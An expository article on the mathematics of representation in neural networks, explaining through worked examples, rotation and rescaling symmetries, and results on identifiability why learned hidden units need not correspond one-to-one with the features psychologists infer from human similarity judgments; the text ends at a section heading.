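# Why the features a neural network learns do not match psychological features one-to-one

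## Units, features and the assumption that they match

An artificial neural network is a computer model that turns inputs, such as photographs, into outputs, such as category names, by passing numbers through layers of simple processing units. Training adjusts the connections between the units until the outputs are right. Nobody specifies what the units in the middle layers should stand for, so they develop whatever patterns of activity help produce the right outputs. The steps between input and output are similarly hidden in people. Cognitive psychologists explain how people judge, categorise and generalise by supposing that they pick out certain features of things, such as an animal's size or whether it looks dangerous.

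Many researchers now use neural networks as models of human perception and thought, but there are mathematical reasons to expect that the features a network learns will not match the features people use one-to-one. The main reason is that weighted sums of a layer's units can often replace the units themselves without changing what the network does or which inputs it treats as alike.

### Units, layers and the activation matrix

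Each unit holds one number, its activation. A connection from one unit to another has a weight, which may be positive or negative, and the sending unit's influence is its activation multiplied by that weight. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.02 give an influence of 0.02. The receiving unit adds up the influences from all the units that connect to it and passes the total through an activation function, often a sharp threshold or a smooth S-shaped curve, to get its own activation.

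Units come in layers. The input layer encodes the stimulus, the output layer gives the answer, and any layers in between are hidden. The modeller usually decides what the input and output units mean. In the encyclopedia's imaginary animal classifier, for example, one input unit stands for "has hooves" and one output unit for "horse". The modeller doesn't assign meanings to hidden units, so the question of what a unit represents arises mostly for them.

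To study a hidden layer, researchers present a set of stimuli and record every unit's activation for each one in a table called the activation matrix, H. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, gives H one row per stimulus and one column per unit. Each row is the layer's encoding of one stimulus, and each column lists one unit's activations across the whole set. Some authors put the stimuli in columns instead, which changes the formulas but not the content. In *Extracting Low-Dimensional Psychological Representations from Convolutional Neural Networks*, Jha, Peterson and Griffiths (2023) used sets of 120 photographs and a late layer of VGG-19, an image-recognition network. The layer had 4,096 units, so each matrix had 120 rows and 4,096 columns.

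An invented layer with two units and four animals is small enough to check by hand:

| Stimulus | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Camel | 5 | 0 |
| Otter | 4 | 3 |
| Seal | 3 | 4 |
| Trout | 0 | 5 |

Each row is a point on a plane, with unit 1 as one axis and unit 2 as the other. With 4,096 units, each row is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the same algebra applies.

The similarity matrix and the unit covariance matrix both summarize H and are easy to confuse. The similarity matrix, HHᵀ, compares stimuli. Each entry is the inner product of two rows, found by multiplying the two stimuli's activations unit by unit and adding the results. The entry for otter and seal is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24, and the entry for camel and trout is 0, so this layer represents otter and seal as very similar and camel and trout as unrelated. The unit covariance matrix compares units by measuring how much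 two columns vary together across the stimuli, after subtracting each unit's average. Both units here average 3, and their covariance is −3 because unit 2 tends to be high where unit 1 is low. For the VGG-19 layer, the similarity matrix would be 120 by 120 and the covariance matrix 4,096 by 4,096.

### What psychologists mean by a feature

In psychology a feature or dimension is a property that a theory credits people with using. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, represented each object as a set of features. These could be parts such as eyes or a mouth, concrete properties such as colour, or abstract ones such as complexity. In Tversky's contrast model, shared features raise similarity and unshared ones lower it:

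S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here A and B are the feature sets of objects a and b, f measures how much a set of features counts, and θ, α and β are weights that can change with the task. For example, the features of a block letter could be its straight strokes. E and F share three strokes, and E has one that F lacks. If every stroke counts as 1 and every weight is 1, the formula gives 3 − 1 − 0 = 2. E and I share one stroke and E has three more, so the formula gives 1 − 3 − 0 = −2.

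The separate weights α and β allow a to be more similar to b than b is to a. Tversky found that 66 of 69 students preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse, and ratings of similarity showed a matching asymmetry. A distance is the same in both directions, so Tversky counted this asymmetry as evidence against theories that treat similarity as closeness in a space.

Roger Shepard's work is the best-known example of such a theory. In *Toward a universal law of generalization for psychological science*, Shepard (1987) began with generalization, the tendency to give a response learned for one stimulus to another. He placed stimuli in a psychological space so that the probability of generalizing depends only on the distance between them, and found that this probability falls roughly exponentially with distance. On this view, a dimension is an axis along which stimuli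 vary in that space, and it need not match any physical scale. For example, the wavelengths of visible light form a line from red to violet, but when Shepard (1994), in *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*, recovered a space from people's similarity data for pure colours, the points fell close to a circle. Red and blue are near opposite ends of the physical range, but they are only a quarter of the way round the circle from each other, closer together than red and green.

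Features and dimensions are not sharply distinct. Tversky noted that feature sets can represent a dimension. For example, tones that differ only in loudness can be represented as nested sets, with each louder tone having all the features of the softer ones and some more. *Multidimensional Scaling, Tree-Fitting, and Clustering* (Shepard, 1980) described methods that turn pairwise similarity data either into spatial dimensions or into trees and clusters, which have no dimensions. Whether people "have" features or dimensions in some domain therefore depends partly on which kind of model the theorist fits.

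Researchers infer psychological features from behaviour, such as ratings of pairs, choices of the odd one out, and the piles into which people sort pictures. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* describes how such tasks yield a stimulus-by-stimulus similarity matrix, from which an algorithm such as multidimensional scaling builds a space. Such studies have become much larger. *Core dimensions of human material perception* reports over 1.8 million judgments of triplets drawn from 600 photographs of materials, and 36 dimensions that a model inferred to account for those judgments. Labels such as "green" and "repetitive" seem to fit these dimensions.

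Asking people to list features does not remove the need for inference. In one of Tversky's studies, 40 people listed the characteristic features of 12 vehicles, and a separate group rated how similar the vehicles were. The number of features two vehicles shared correlated 0.68 with their rated similarity. This is fairly good evidence that the lists capture something people use, but it does not show that each listed feature contributes separately to the judgment. Tversky also warned that any test of the contrast model presupposes an interpretation of the features, so a failed prediction may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong ones. A later critique, *On the similarity of features*, argues that people identify features by judging similarity, so features cannot be fixed in advance, independently of context. This objection applies most strongly to lists that people write down. Dimensions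 fitted to judgments alone partly avoid it, though someone still has to look at the pictures that score high on a dimension and decide what they have in common.

### Local and distributed representation

In the 1986 chapter *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart called a scheme with one unit for each entity a local representation. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units represents each entity, and each unit helps represent many entities. The three remarked that the simplicity of the local scheme had led many people to "simply assume" that it was the best way to use parallel hardware. Alternatives with "no one-to-one correspondence between concepts and hardware units" had to be justified by greater efficiency or by useful properties that local schemes lack.

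That remark is about how to build a network. It doesn't imply that a network will learn a unit for each concept, and the chapter gives reasons to doubt that it will. One comes from a calculation about coarse coding, in which each unit covers a wide zone and the zones overlap. Suppose a set of units encodes the position of a dot, and each unit switches on when the dot is inside its circular zone. As the dot moves along a line, the pattern of active units changes each time it crosses the edge of a zone, so more crossings mean a finer encoding. With n units whose zones have radius r, in k dimensions, accuracy grows in proportion to n × rᵏ⁻¹. Doubling the radius in six dimensions therefore improves accuracy by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. If the zones are small and don't overlap, accuracy grows only as the kth root of n. Wide, overlapping zones therefore encode position more accurately, provided that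 only a few things need encoding at once.

Hinton and colleagues also trained a small network to link 20 three-letter strings to arbitrary meanings through 20 middle units. After training, each middle unit helped to represent many words, even though there were enough units for each word to have its own. Removing one unit typically caused slightly more errors on several words, whereas with one unit per word it would have lost a single word completely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced the exact meaning of another word.

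"Distributed" can also have a weaker meaning. Hinton and colleagues sometimes describe each active unit as a "microfeature" of the item. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's animal classifier, "horse" is a pattern over many input units, but each unit still stands for one property, such as having hooves, so the code is distributed for animals but local for features. A network can therefore lack a "horse" unit and still have units that match psychological features. The units fail to match only if the features themselves are spread over units, as in coarse coding. The encyclopedia describes this as the common case for hidden units.

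### The one-to-one assumption

The assumption is that learned dimensions correspond one-to-one with the properties people use. In the simplest version, the learned dimensions are the units, the columns of H. A dimension corresponds to a property if its value rises and falls with that property across stimuli and does not change when only other properties change.

The assumption that units and psychological features match one-to-one fails if a unit is active for both red things and round things, if a property is encoded across three hundred units, or if a unit tracks a quirk of the camera that people ignore. A network may also have no good representation of a property anywhere. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that networks represent some human concepts well, such as food and animals, and others badly, such as royal objects.

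Researchers often look for only a partial match between learned and psychological features. Jha and colleagues raise the possibility that a network's thousands of features contain the psychological ones "as a subset". Each psychological feature would then have a corresponding learned dimension, but some learned dimensions could have no psychological counterpart.

The claim that the network contains the same information is weaker still. It requires only that one can work out the property from the activations, whether or not any single unit tracks it. Suppose people sort the four animals above by whether they live both on land and in water, putting otter and seal in one group and camel and trout in the other. Neither unit tracks this distinction, since unit 1's activation falls steadily from camel to trout and unit 2's rises steadily. But the sum of the two activations is 7 for otter and seal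 and 5 for camel and trout, which separates the animals the same way people do.

A weighted sum of this kind, treated as a candidate feature, is a direction in the layer's space. A basis is a set of just enough axes to describe the activations completely. The two units are one basis for the invented layer. The sum (unit 1 plus unit 2) and the difference (unit 2 minus unit 1) are another, because subtracting the difference from the sum and halving the result gives unit 1, and adding the two and halving the result gives unit 2. In some models the axes do have fixed meanings. Klabunde and colleagues, for example, mention word representations with axes that run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark". For an ordinary hidden layer, a researcher has to show that the unit axes have fixed meanings.

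Evidence that a network contains the information needed to predict human judgments is easy to mistake for evidence that its units match psychological features. Jha and colleagues predicted people's similarity ratings of animal photographs fairly well from only six dimensions (an R² of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect prediction). Each dimension is a weighted sum over all 4,096 units, with weights fitted to the human ratings. The result shows that the information is present and compact, but not whether any single unit carries a piece of it.

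The same mismatch appears in theoretical work. Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, likened the mapping from physical stimuli into psychological space to the best mapping from a network's input to its hidden units. But the hidden units in the network they built do not each correspond to a psychological dimension. The network covers a single dimension, such as the pitch of tones, and each hidden unit stands for a range of values along it, so many units together represent one dimension. More recently, *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) compared individual dimensions directly and reported many network dimensions that people can interpret and that seemed well aligned with human ones. On closer comparison, they only approximated the human dimensions and were less consistent than one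 would expect if each tracked a single property.

The underlying question is identifiability. Something is identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely, or up to a named set of changes. If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, they are not identifiable. If we also know that their product is 24, they must be 4 and 6, and only their order is unknown. Networks are usually like the first case. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, call a network's structure non-identifiable when networks with different structures compute the same outputs from the same inputs. The simplest cause is renumbering the hidden units, which is harmless here because it only reorders the columns. Replacing the units with their sums and differences is a problem because it changes what each column tracks.

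A one-to-one match requires both the hidden units and the psychological features to be identifiable, meaning uniquely determined. If training could as easily have produced a different set of units, or if people's judgments fit several different lists of features, the match depends partly on which set or list the researcher chose.

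## How recombining units can leave behaviour and similarities unchanged

Wherever a network only multiplies and adds, its units are not identifiable, because infinitely many other sets of units could do the same job.

Take a hidden layer whose activations for one stimulus are h, a column of n numbers with one for each unit. The next layer begins by forming weighted sums of those numbers. If W is the table of weights, with one row for each receiving unit, the sums are Wh. Now swap the n units for n weighted sums of them, so that the layer holds Ah in place of h. The matrix A has to be invertible, which means that another matrix, A⁻¹, turns Ah back into h and the swap loses no information. If the next layer's weights change from W to WA⁻¹ at the same time, the sums come out as

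(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = W(A⁻¹A)h = Wh

The next layer therefore receives the same input as before for every possible stimulus, so the network's outputs don't change. The same cancellation applies to any linear readout, which is a weighted sum of the units that a researcher uses to predict something, such as people's ratings. The row of weights wA⁻¹ applied to Ah gives the same predictions as the row w applied to h.

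The swap preserves every linear readout, but it preserves similarities between stimuli only for some choices of A. The activation matrix H has one row per stimulus, so the swap turns H into HAᵀ and the similarity matrix HHᵀ into HAᵀAHᵀ. If A is a rotation Q, then QᵀQ is the identity matrix and every inner product between stimuli stays the same, as do distances and angles, which depend only on inner products. For most other choices of A, AᵀA does not cancel and the similarities change.

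A rotation Q changes the unit covariance matrix C to QCQᵀ, which usually has different entries. The rotation preserves the stimulus-by-stimulus similarity matrix and the eigenvalues of C, which are the variances along the principal axes of the activations. Saying that rotated layers have "the same covariance structure" is therefore too loose. C stays the same under every rotation only if it is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that all units have equal variance and no two are correlated. Otherwise, the activations vary more in some directions than in others, and a rotation that exchanged two directions with different variances would change C.

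Rotating the activations of the layer that coded camel, otter, seal and trout by 45° changes the variances of its two units from 3.5 each to 0.5 and 6.5, and their covariance from −3 to 0. It does not change the inner products between the animals' activation vectors.

### Four animals, three sets of units

Suppose one unit codes an animal's size and another its fierceness. A 45° rotation replaces them with (size + fierceness)/√2 and (fierceness − size)/√2. Another recombination keeps the size unit and replaces the fierceness unit with the sum of the two, but this is not a rotation.

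| Animal | Size, fierceness | Rotated units | Size, size + fierceness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | (2, 0) | (1.41, −1.41) | (2, 2) |
| Weasel | (0, 2) | (1.41, 1.41) | (0, 2) |
| Lion | (2, 2) | (2.83, 0) | (2, 4) |
| Mouse | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The rotation preserves every similarity. Cow and weasel have an inner product of 0 in the original units, and in the rotated ones it is 1.41 × 1.41 − 1.41 × 1.41, which is also 0. Cow and lion have an inner product of 4 in both. The unit covariance is also unchanged, because this is the special case in which the original units have equal variances (both 1) and a covariance of 0. Suppose a unit in the next layer adds size and fierceness, perhaps to determine a safe distance from the animal. Its output is 2 for the cow, 2 for the weasel, 4 for the lion and 0 for the mouse. With weights of 1.41 and 0 on the rotated units, it produces the same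 four numbers.

But the units now represent different features. The original layer has a size unit and a fierceness unit. The rotated layer has one unit for how formidable an animal is overall and another for how fierce it is relative to its size. The lion and the mouse score the same on this second unit. If people judge these animals by size and fierceness, only the original layer's units match psychological features one-to-one. No test of outputs, similarities or unit covariances could distinguish the two layers. Rotating by any angle other than 45° would also preserve all of these quantities.

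The recombination in the last column preserves less, because it changes the similarities between animals. The next layer can still compute size plus fierceness by putting a weight of 0 on the size unit and 1 on the sum, and it can compute fierceness alone by subtracting size from the sum, so no linear readout is lost. But the inner product of cow and weasel rises from 0 to 4, because both animals now score 2 on the summed unit. The lion's inner products with the cow and the weasel were both 4, and are now 12 and 8. A researcher comparing similarity matrices would conclude that this network represents the animals differently, although it gives the same answers about them.

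### Dependence inside one network

The same algebra applies within a single network when some of its units are weighted sums of others. If a layer has a size unit x, a fierceness unit y and an overall threat unit z = x + y, then it is also true that x = z − y and y = z − x. The activations don't show which unit is derived from the other two, so one could describe the layer as coding size and fierceness, or size and overall threat. In either case, the third unit is redundant.

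The size of a unit's outgoing weight is poor evidence of how much the output depends on the feature that the unit tracks. The next layer can compute size plus fierceness by putting a weight of 1 + t on both x and y and a weight of −t on z, for any number t, because (1 + t)(x + y) − tz = x + y. When t is 0 the next layer ignores z, and when t is −1 it ignores x and y.

When there are fewer stimuli than units, the activations of some units must be exact weighted sums of the activations of others. Each activation matrix that Jha and colleagues recorded has only 120 rows, one per photograph, so at most 120 of its 4,096 columns are linearly independent. Some group of 120 or fewer units is therefore enough to calculate the activations of all the others, which number at least 3,976. Choosing a different group would change which units appear to depend on the others. These equations hold because there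 are so few stimuli, and new photographs would usually break them, so we can learn little about the network from them.

In *Neural Dependencies Emerging from Learning Massive Categories*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2023) looked for dependence that holds, at least approximately, for almost every image. They studied image classifiers that were standard at the time, trained on the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. Such a network gives each category a raw score, called a logit, and chooses the category with the highest score. For a given target category, they searched for a weighted sum of the other 999 logits that predicted the target's logit with a small average squared error. They added a penalty on the total size of the weights, which drives most of them to exactly zero and leaves only a few categories in the sum.

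In the network ResNet-50, the score for the great white egret was roughly 0.57 times the score for ostrich, plus 0.36 times blue heron, 0.31 times spoonbill and 0.03 times white stork, with a relative error of 6.8%. When this sum replaced the egret score, with no retraining, the network still recognised 92% of egret photographs, the same as before. Overall accuracy also stayed at 64.9%, but that is a weak check because egrets are only one category in a thousand. The approximation was less accurate in other cases. In the smaller ResNet-18, a sum of four other scores replaced the jellyfish score with an error of 18.7%, and recognition of jellyfish fell from 84% to 72%.

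Some of the weights look odd. For example, the score for the komondor, a breed of dog, depended partly on the score for a swab, perhaps because the dog's corded coat looks like a mop. Feng and colleagues also found dependencies between separately trained networks with different architectures. Four bird scores from ResNet-50 predicted Swin-T's bustard score, though with an error of 20.7%. The researchers attribute these dependencies to redundancy among the many categories, whose scores vary together so closely that some add almost no information.

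Although these output units have fixed meanings, it is partly a choice to write the egret score, rather than another category's, as a combination of the others. One could rearrange the equation to give the ostrich score in terms of egret, heron, spoonbill and stork, although dividing by 0.57 would make the absolute error about 1.75 times as large. The choice can therefore affect the size of the error when the dependence is approximate, but not when it is exact, because the error is then zero in every arrangement.

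### What an activation function rules out

So far the layer has only multiplied and added. Most hidden layers also apply an activation function to each unit separately, and the exact argument does not extend to them. A common activation function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Applied to the rotated animals, ReLU would change the cow's −1.41 to 0 and move the cow to (1.41, 0), exactly halfway between the mouse and the lion. Any weighted sum of the two units, even with a constant added, would then give the cow the average of the mouse's value and the lion's. For size, that average is 1, but the correct value is 2. Size plus fierceness still comes out correctly, because it depends only on the first rotated unit, but no weighted sum of the two units can recover the other readouts.

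A researcher who has recorded H can always describe it in rotated axes, because the rotation is applied to the recorded values after the ReLU and doesn't change the network. But a second network with the same architecture can have units with the rotated activations only if some change to the weights before the ReLU produces them.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which recombinations a network can carry out in this way. Write σ for the activation function, applied to each unit separately. They looked for invertible matrices A that have a partner B such that σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every input x. In other words, recombining the sums before the activation function has the same effect as some recombination afterwards, which the next layer can then undo. The answer depends on the function:

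| Activation function | Recombinations allowed before it |
|---|---|
| None (the output equals the input) | Every invertible matrix |
| Sigmoid (a smooth S-shaped curve) | Renumbering the units |
| ReLU | Renumbering, and multiplying each unit by a positive number |
| Leaky ReLU (shrinks negative numbers, without removing them) | The same as for ReLU |
| Gaussian (a bell-shaped curve) | Renumbering, and flipping the sign of any unit |
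| Fixed power, such as the square or cube | Renumbering, and multiplying each unit by any non-zero number |

The ReLU row holds because doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output. A network can therefore double the size unit's input and halve its outgoing weights without changing what the network computes. Godfrey and colleagues show that every layer can be changed this way at once. Each layer applies its own recombination to its incoming weights and cancels the one from the layer before, so the network still computes the same function.

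They also prove that the unit axes form a privileged basis under ReLU, a set of axes that the architecture treats differently from other directions. The allowed changes turn each unit's positive axis into some unit's positive axis, and no other finite set of directions is preserved in this way unless it also includes the negative axes. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that this may justify the common practice of interpreting single units in ReLU networks.

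Unlike a rotation, rescaling a unit changes similarities. For example, doubling the size unit raises the cow's inner product with itself from 4 to 16. Of the changes in the ReLU row, only renumbering the units preserves both the outputs and the whole similarity matrix for every set of stimuli, and renumbering doesn't change what any unit tracks. The exact version of the argument therefore barely applies to a ReLU layer. Rotation can still happen approximately, or in some way that doesn't involve these symmetries, but the algebra no longer guarantees it.

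The table lists changes that work for every possible input, but more changes are possible when the set of stimuli is limited. Suppose the sums reaching the original size and fierceness units were already the non-negative values in the animal table. We can then rotate them and add 1.41 to the second rotated unit before the ReLU. The cow's value on that unit becomes 0, the weasel's 2.83, and the lion's and mouse's 1.41. Nothing is negative, so the ReLU changes nothing, and the next layer can subtract the 1.41. The rotated network therefore gives the right outputs for all four animals. The distances between the animals also stay the same, though their inner products change. A fifth animal with a size of 3 and no fierceness would fall below zero on the second unit, so the ReLU would change its value and subtracting 1.41 would no longer undo the shift.

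Separately trained networks seem to differ by more than the ReLU symmetries allow. Godfrey and colleagues trained pairs of small image classifiers from different random starting weights, then joined the early layers of one to the later layers of the other through a connecting layer. When the connecting layer could freely recombine channels (groups of units that apply the same weights at different places in the image), the joined network was nearly as accurate as the originals. When it could only renumber and rescale the channels, the loss of accuracy was larger but stayed below 10% at every layer except one. So renumbering and rescaling explain much of the difference between the networks, and the remainder seems to involve mixing units.

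Free recombination does remain wherever no activation function stands between one set of weights and the next. Three such places are common:

- Embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers that stand for words, products or other items, when the network uses them only in weighted sums.
- A final hidden layer with no activation function, whose values go straight into the sums that form the output. (The output units themselves are not free, because each has a label.)
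- Linear pathways, such as residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output.

Godfrey and colleagues note that ConvNeXt, an image network, applies no activation function to the result of this last addition. However, all the layers that a residual pathway joins must undergo the same recombination, or the quantities being added would no longer be expressed in the same axes.

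How freely units can be recombined depends on the training procedure as well as the architecture. Many training procedures include weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and doubling a unit's incoming weights while halving its outgoing ones changes the penalty. Weight decay therefore removes much of the freedom to rescale units, but not the freedom to rotate a linear layer, because a rotation leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged. Training could still favour the unit axes for other reasons, so researchers run rotation experiments on trained networks.

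### Describing a network by its units or by its patterns

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky analysed the choice of axes in "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models", a chapter in the second volume of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). One can describe a network's state by the activation of each unit or by how strongly various meaningful patterns of activity are present. In *Harmonic Grammar*, Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky (1990) call the change from the first description to the second a "rotation of the coordinates" that lays the new axes along the meaningful patterns. They use "rotation" more loosely than the algebra above, because meaningful patterns needn't be at right angles to one another. The change of axes is therefore in general an invertible A and may not preserve similarities.

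A purely linear network can be described equally well by its units or by its patterns of activity. If the activations change from h to Wh at each step, and the pattern strengths are p = Ah, then p changes to (AWA⁻¹)p, which is the same kind of rule with different weights. One could treat the patterns as the units of another network and predict the original network's behaviour without mentioning the original units. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, calls the two levels isomorphic in this case.

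An activation function σ breaks the equivalence. The rule for the patterns becomes p → Aσ(WA⁻¹p), and because σ acts on each unit separately, updating the patterns exactly requires translating them back to units, applying σ and translating the result into patterns again. Smolensky argues that the pattern description is still approximately right for most networks of the period, because each unit first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, and learning usually changes only the weights in that sum. The approximation should be close where σ is nearly linear over the range of sums that occur, and poor where σ cuts many of them off, as the ReLU does in the cow example.

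According to Smolensky, the exact laws apply to individual units, while concepts are represented by patterns of activity across many units. If he is right, the privileged basis of a ReLU network is the wrong place to look for psychological features. An activation function can make the unit axes mathematically special without making them correspond to any feature people use.

The pattern axes are not sharply defined either. Smolensky takes up a suggestion that the pattern for coffee can be found by subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee. The remainder includes features such as a burnt odour and brown liquid touching porcelain. Starting from a can of coffee gives a different remainder, without the porcelain. Smolensky expects such patterns to share only a family resemblance. If so, a researcher who wants a single "coffee" direction has to choose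 one of them or take an average.

### Rescaled embeddings and cosine similarity

Embeddings are one place where units can be recombined without changing the network's behaviour, but doing so can change cosine similarity, a widely used measure. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between them. Rotating both embeddings together doesn't change it, but multiplying each axis by a different number can.

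In the original units, the lion's cosine similarity is 0.71 with both the cow and the weasel. Tripling the fierceness axis moves the lion to (2, 6) and the weasel to (0, 6), so the lion's similarity rises to 0.95 with the weasel and falls to 0.32 with the cow. Tripling the size axis instead swaps these two similarities. In either case, the model makes the same predictions as before if its weights on the tripled axis are divided by three.

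In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) analysed this problem in a simple type of recommender system. The system learns an embedding for each user and each item, such as a film, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the inner product of their embeddings. If P holds the user embeddings and B the item embeddings, one row each, the predictions are PBᵀ. Let D be a diagonal matrix, which scales each axis separately. Replacing P with PD and B with BD⁻¹ does not change the predictions, because D and D⁻¹ cancel, but it changes the cosine similarities between items.

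The penalty used to prevent overfitting determines whether training removes this freedom. Steck and colleagues compared two common penalties. The first applies only to the part of the model in which D cancels, so every choice of D is equally good. If the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, some choice of D makes the cosine similarity between any two different items exactly zero. The second applies to the user embeddings and the item embeddings separately, much like weight decay. This removes the freedom to choose D and leaves only rotations, which don't change cosine similarity, so the similarities are unique. In earlier experiments, however, the penalty that leaves D free had given better predictions on new data.

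Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items that fell into five known clusters, and fitted embeddings with 50 dimensions. Under the penalty that leaves D free, three reasonable choices of D gave very different item similarities from the same data, with the same predictions. Their mathematics covers only linear models, but they expect deeper networks to have similar problems or worse, because different layers often have different penalties and each penalty implicitly sets a scaling. They suggest several remedies, including training on cosine similarity directly and comparing users by their predicted scores, which don't depend on D. They leave open whether unique similarities, where they exist, are the ones that best capture meaning.

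*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the result but attributes it to how the model is trained. It proposes keeping every item embedding at length 1 during training, as several widely used methods already do. This generally rules out rescaling the axes, because rescaling would change the length of some embeddings. Normalising the embeddings after training doesn't help, because the accidental scaling has already changed the angles between them.

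The argument works for most sets of embeddings, but Bouhsine's proof wrongly implies that it works for all of them. Two items at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have a cosine similarity of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 moves them to (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Both still have length 1, but their cosine similarity is now 0.5. When many items point in varied directions, no such rescaling keeps them all at length 1, so the cosines are as well determined as Bouhsine says. The axes remain undetermined because every rotation keeps all the embeddings at length 1.

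## Networks that compute the same function with different hidden features

Recombining a layer's units shows that one hidden layer can replace another, but not how much a network's function, its rule for turning inputs into outputs, determines about the hidden layer. The function might require the layer to contain certain features or to represent certain stimuli similarly. Researchers have answered this question completely for linear networks with two layers of weights and partially for nonlinear networks with a single hidden layer.

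### The solutions to a linear task

Braun and colleagues studied a network that turns an input x into hidden activations W₁x, then into an output W₂W₁x. The training data constrain only the product W₂W₁, and only for the kinds of input in the data. Braun and colleagues call the set of all weight settings with the lowest possible training error the solution manifold. Within this set, W₁ and W₂ can change continuously, along with all the hidden activations, while the outputs on the training data stay the same.

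Part of the freedom to change the hidden features comes from replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹. The rest comes from information that the task doesn't need. If the backgrounds of photographs vary but don't affect the answer, the hidden layer can discard that variation, or keep it if the output weights cancel it. The weights on input patterns that never occur in training are also free.

Braun and colleagues studied a network that learned where items belong in a tree of categories. They found a solution in which a plot of the items' hidden activations has the shape of an elephant. The outputs are still correct, but the similarity matrix of the hidden activations reflects the drawing instead of the tree. Changing only the output weights, W₂, changes the function but leaves every hidden activation as it was. Function and similarity are therefore doubly dissociated, meaning that two networks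 can match in either one and differ in the other.

### Linear solutions with a unique similarity matrix

Requiring the weights to be small removes most of this freedom. Suppose a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output must multiply its input by four. Its two weights could be 1 and 4, 4 and 1, or 2 and 2, and the sums of their squares are 17, 17 and 8. The smallest possible sum is 8, so a network with the smallest weights must have a hidden activation of either 2 or -2 times the input. Braun and colleagues show that in larger linear networks, minimizing the sum of squared weights fixes the hidden activations up to a rotation. This fixes the similarity matrix completely, but two such networks may have no matching units.

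Minimising a different quantity, such as the sum of the squared hidden activations and the squared output weights, can give a different unique similarity matrix. In the category task, where each item's input was a random vector, minimising this sum produced a matrix that reflected the tree. Minimising the size of the weights produced a matrix that mixed the tree with accidental similarities between the input vectors. The two matrices coincide if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Otherwise, the "correct" geometry for a task depends on which quantity is minimised.

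Braun and colleagues also looked for practical advantages that might favour some solutions over others. The extra error from input noise depends only on the size of the product W₂W₁, and performance on new data depends only on the product itself, so neither distinguishes between solutions that compute the same function. Noise in the weights does, because errors in W₂ multiply the hidden activations H, and W₂ multiplies errors in W₁. Large activations and large output weights therefore both make the network more sensitive to weight noise. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra error grows with ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The solutions that tolerate weight noise best are those that minimise this sum, and they all have the same similarity matrix.

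Simulations with ReLU networks gave similar results. Braun and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. In one network, they reshaped the hidden activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted digit for any training image. Keeping the predicted digits is a looser requirement than keeping the exact outputs, but changes that kept the exact outputs could also make the similarity matrix uninformative about the task. Adding superfluous units, duplicating units or rescaling them made the networks more sensitive to weight noise, though duplication increased sensitivity less because the noise in the copies partly averages out.

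### Three changes that preserve a nonlinear function

Godfrey and colleagues' result that a ReLU layer permits only renumbering and rescaling concerns invertible recombinations of a fixed number of units. A layer with spare units has more freedom. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, analysed a broad catalogue of ways to change the weights of a network with one hidden layer without changing its output for any input. They proved that all of these affect the hidden activations through three operations and their reverses:

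- Adding a feature. A new unit with an outgoing weight of 0 has no effect on the output, whatever it responds to. Several new units can also have non-zero outgoing weights that cancel.
- Duplicating a feature. Two copies of a unit, each with half the original outgoing weight, do the work of one.
- Scaling a feature. In a ReLU network, this is the rescaling that Godfrey and colleagues' result permits.

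The function still constrains which features the hidden layer can have. A ReLU unit's activation bends where its weighted sum crosses zero. If the bends of the units at a given place don't cancel, the function has a kink there, and every network these operations can reach must have at least one unit that bends there. Theiss and colleagues call such features essential and the others auxiliary. The function doesn't determine which side of the kink the unit is active on. Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, switching sides changes the output only by a linear term, which other units may be able to supply. The constraint is stronger for some other activation functions, including the Gaussian and tanh (an S-shaped curve centred on zero), where every feature in the smallest version of the network persists in every larger version, up to scaling.

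So the function guarantees a minimum set of features, but it doesn't limit what else the layer contains or how much each feature contributes to similarity. For ReLU networks, the similarity matrix splits accordingly:

HHᵀ = Σ γᵢ fᵢfᵢᵀ + Σ δⱼ uⱼuⱼᵀ

Each f is a column of an essential feature's activations for every stimulus, and each u is the corresponding column for an auxiliary feature. The table ffᵀ contains the product of the feature's activations for each pair of stimuli. Scaling can give the strengths γ and δ any positive values without changing the function.

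### Six networks that solve the same small task

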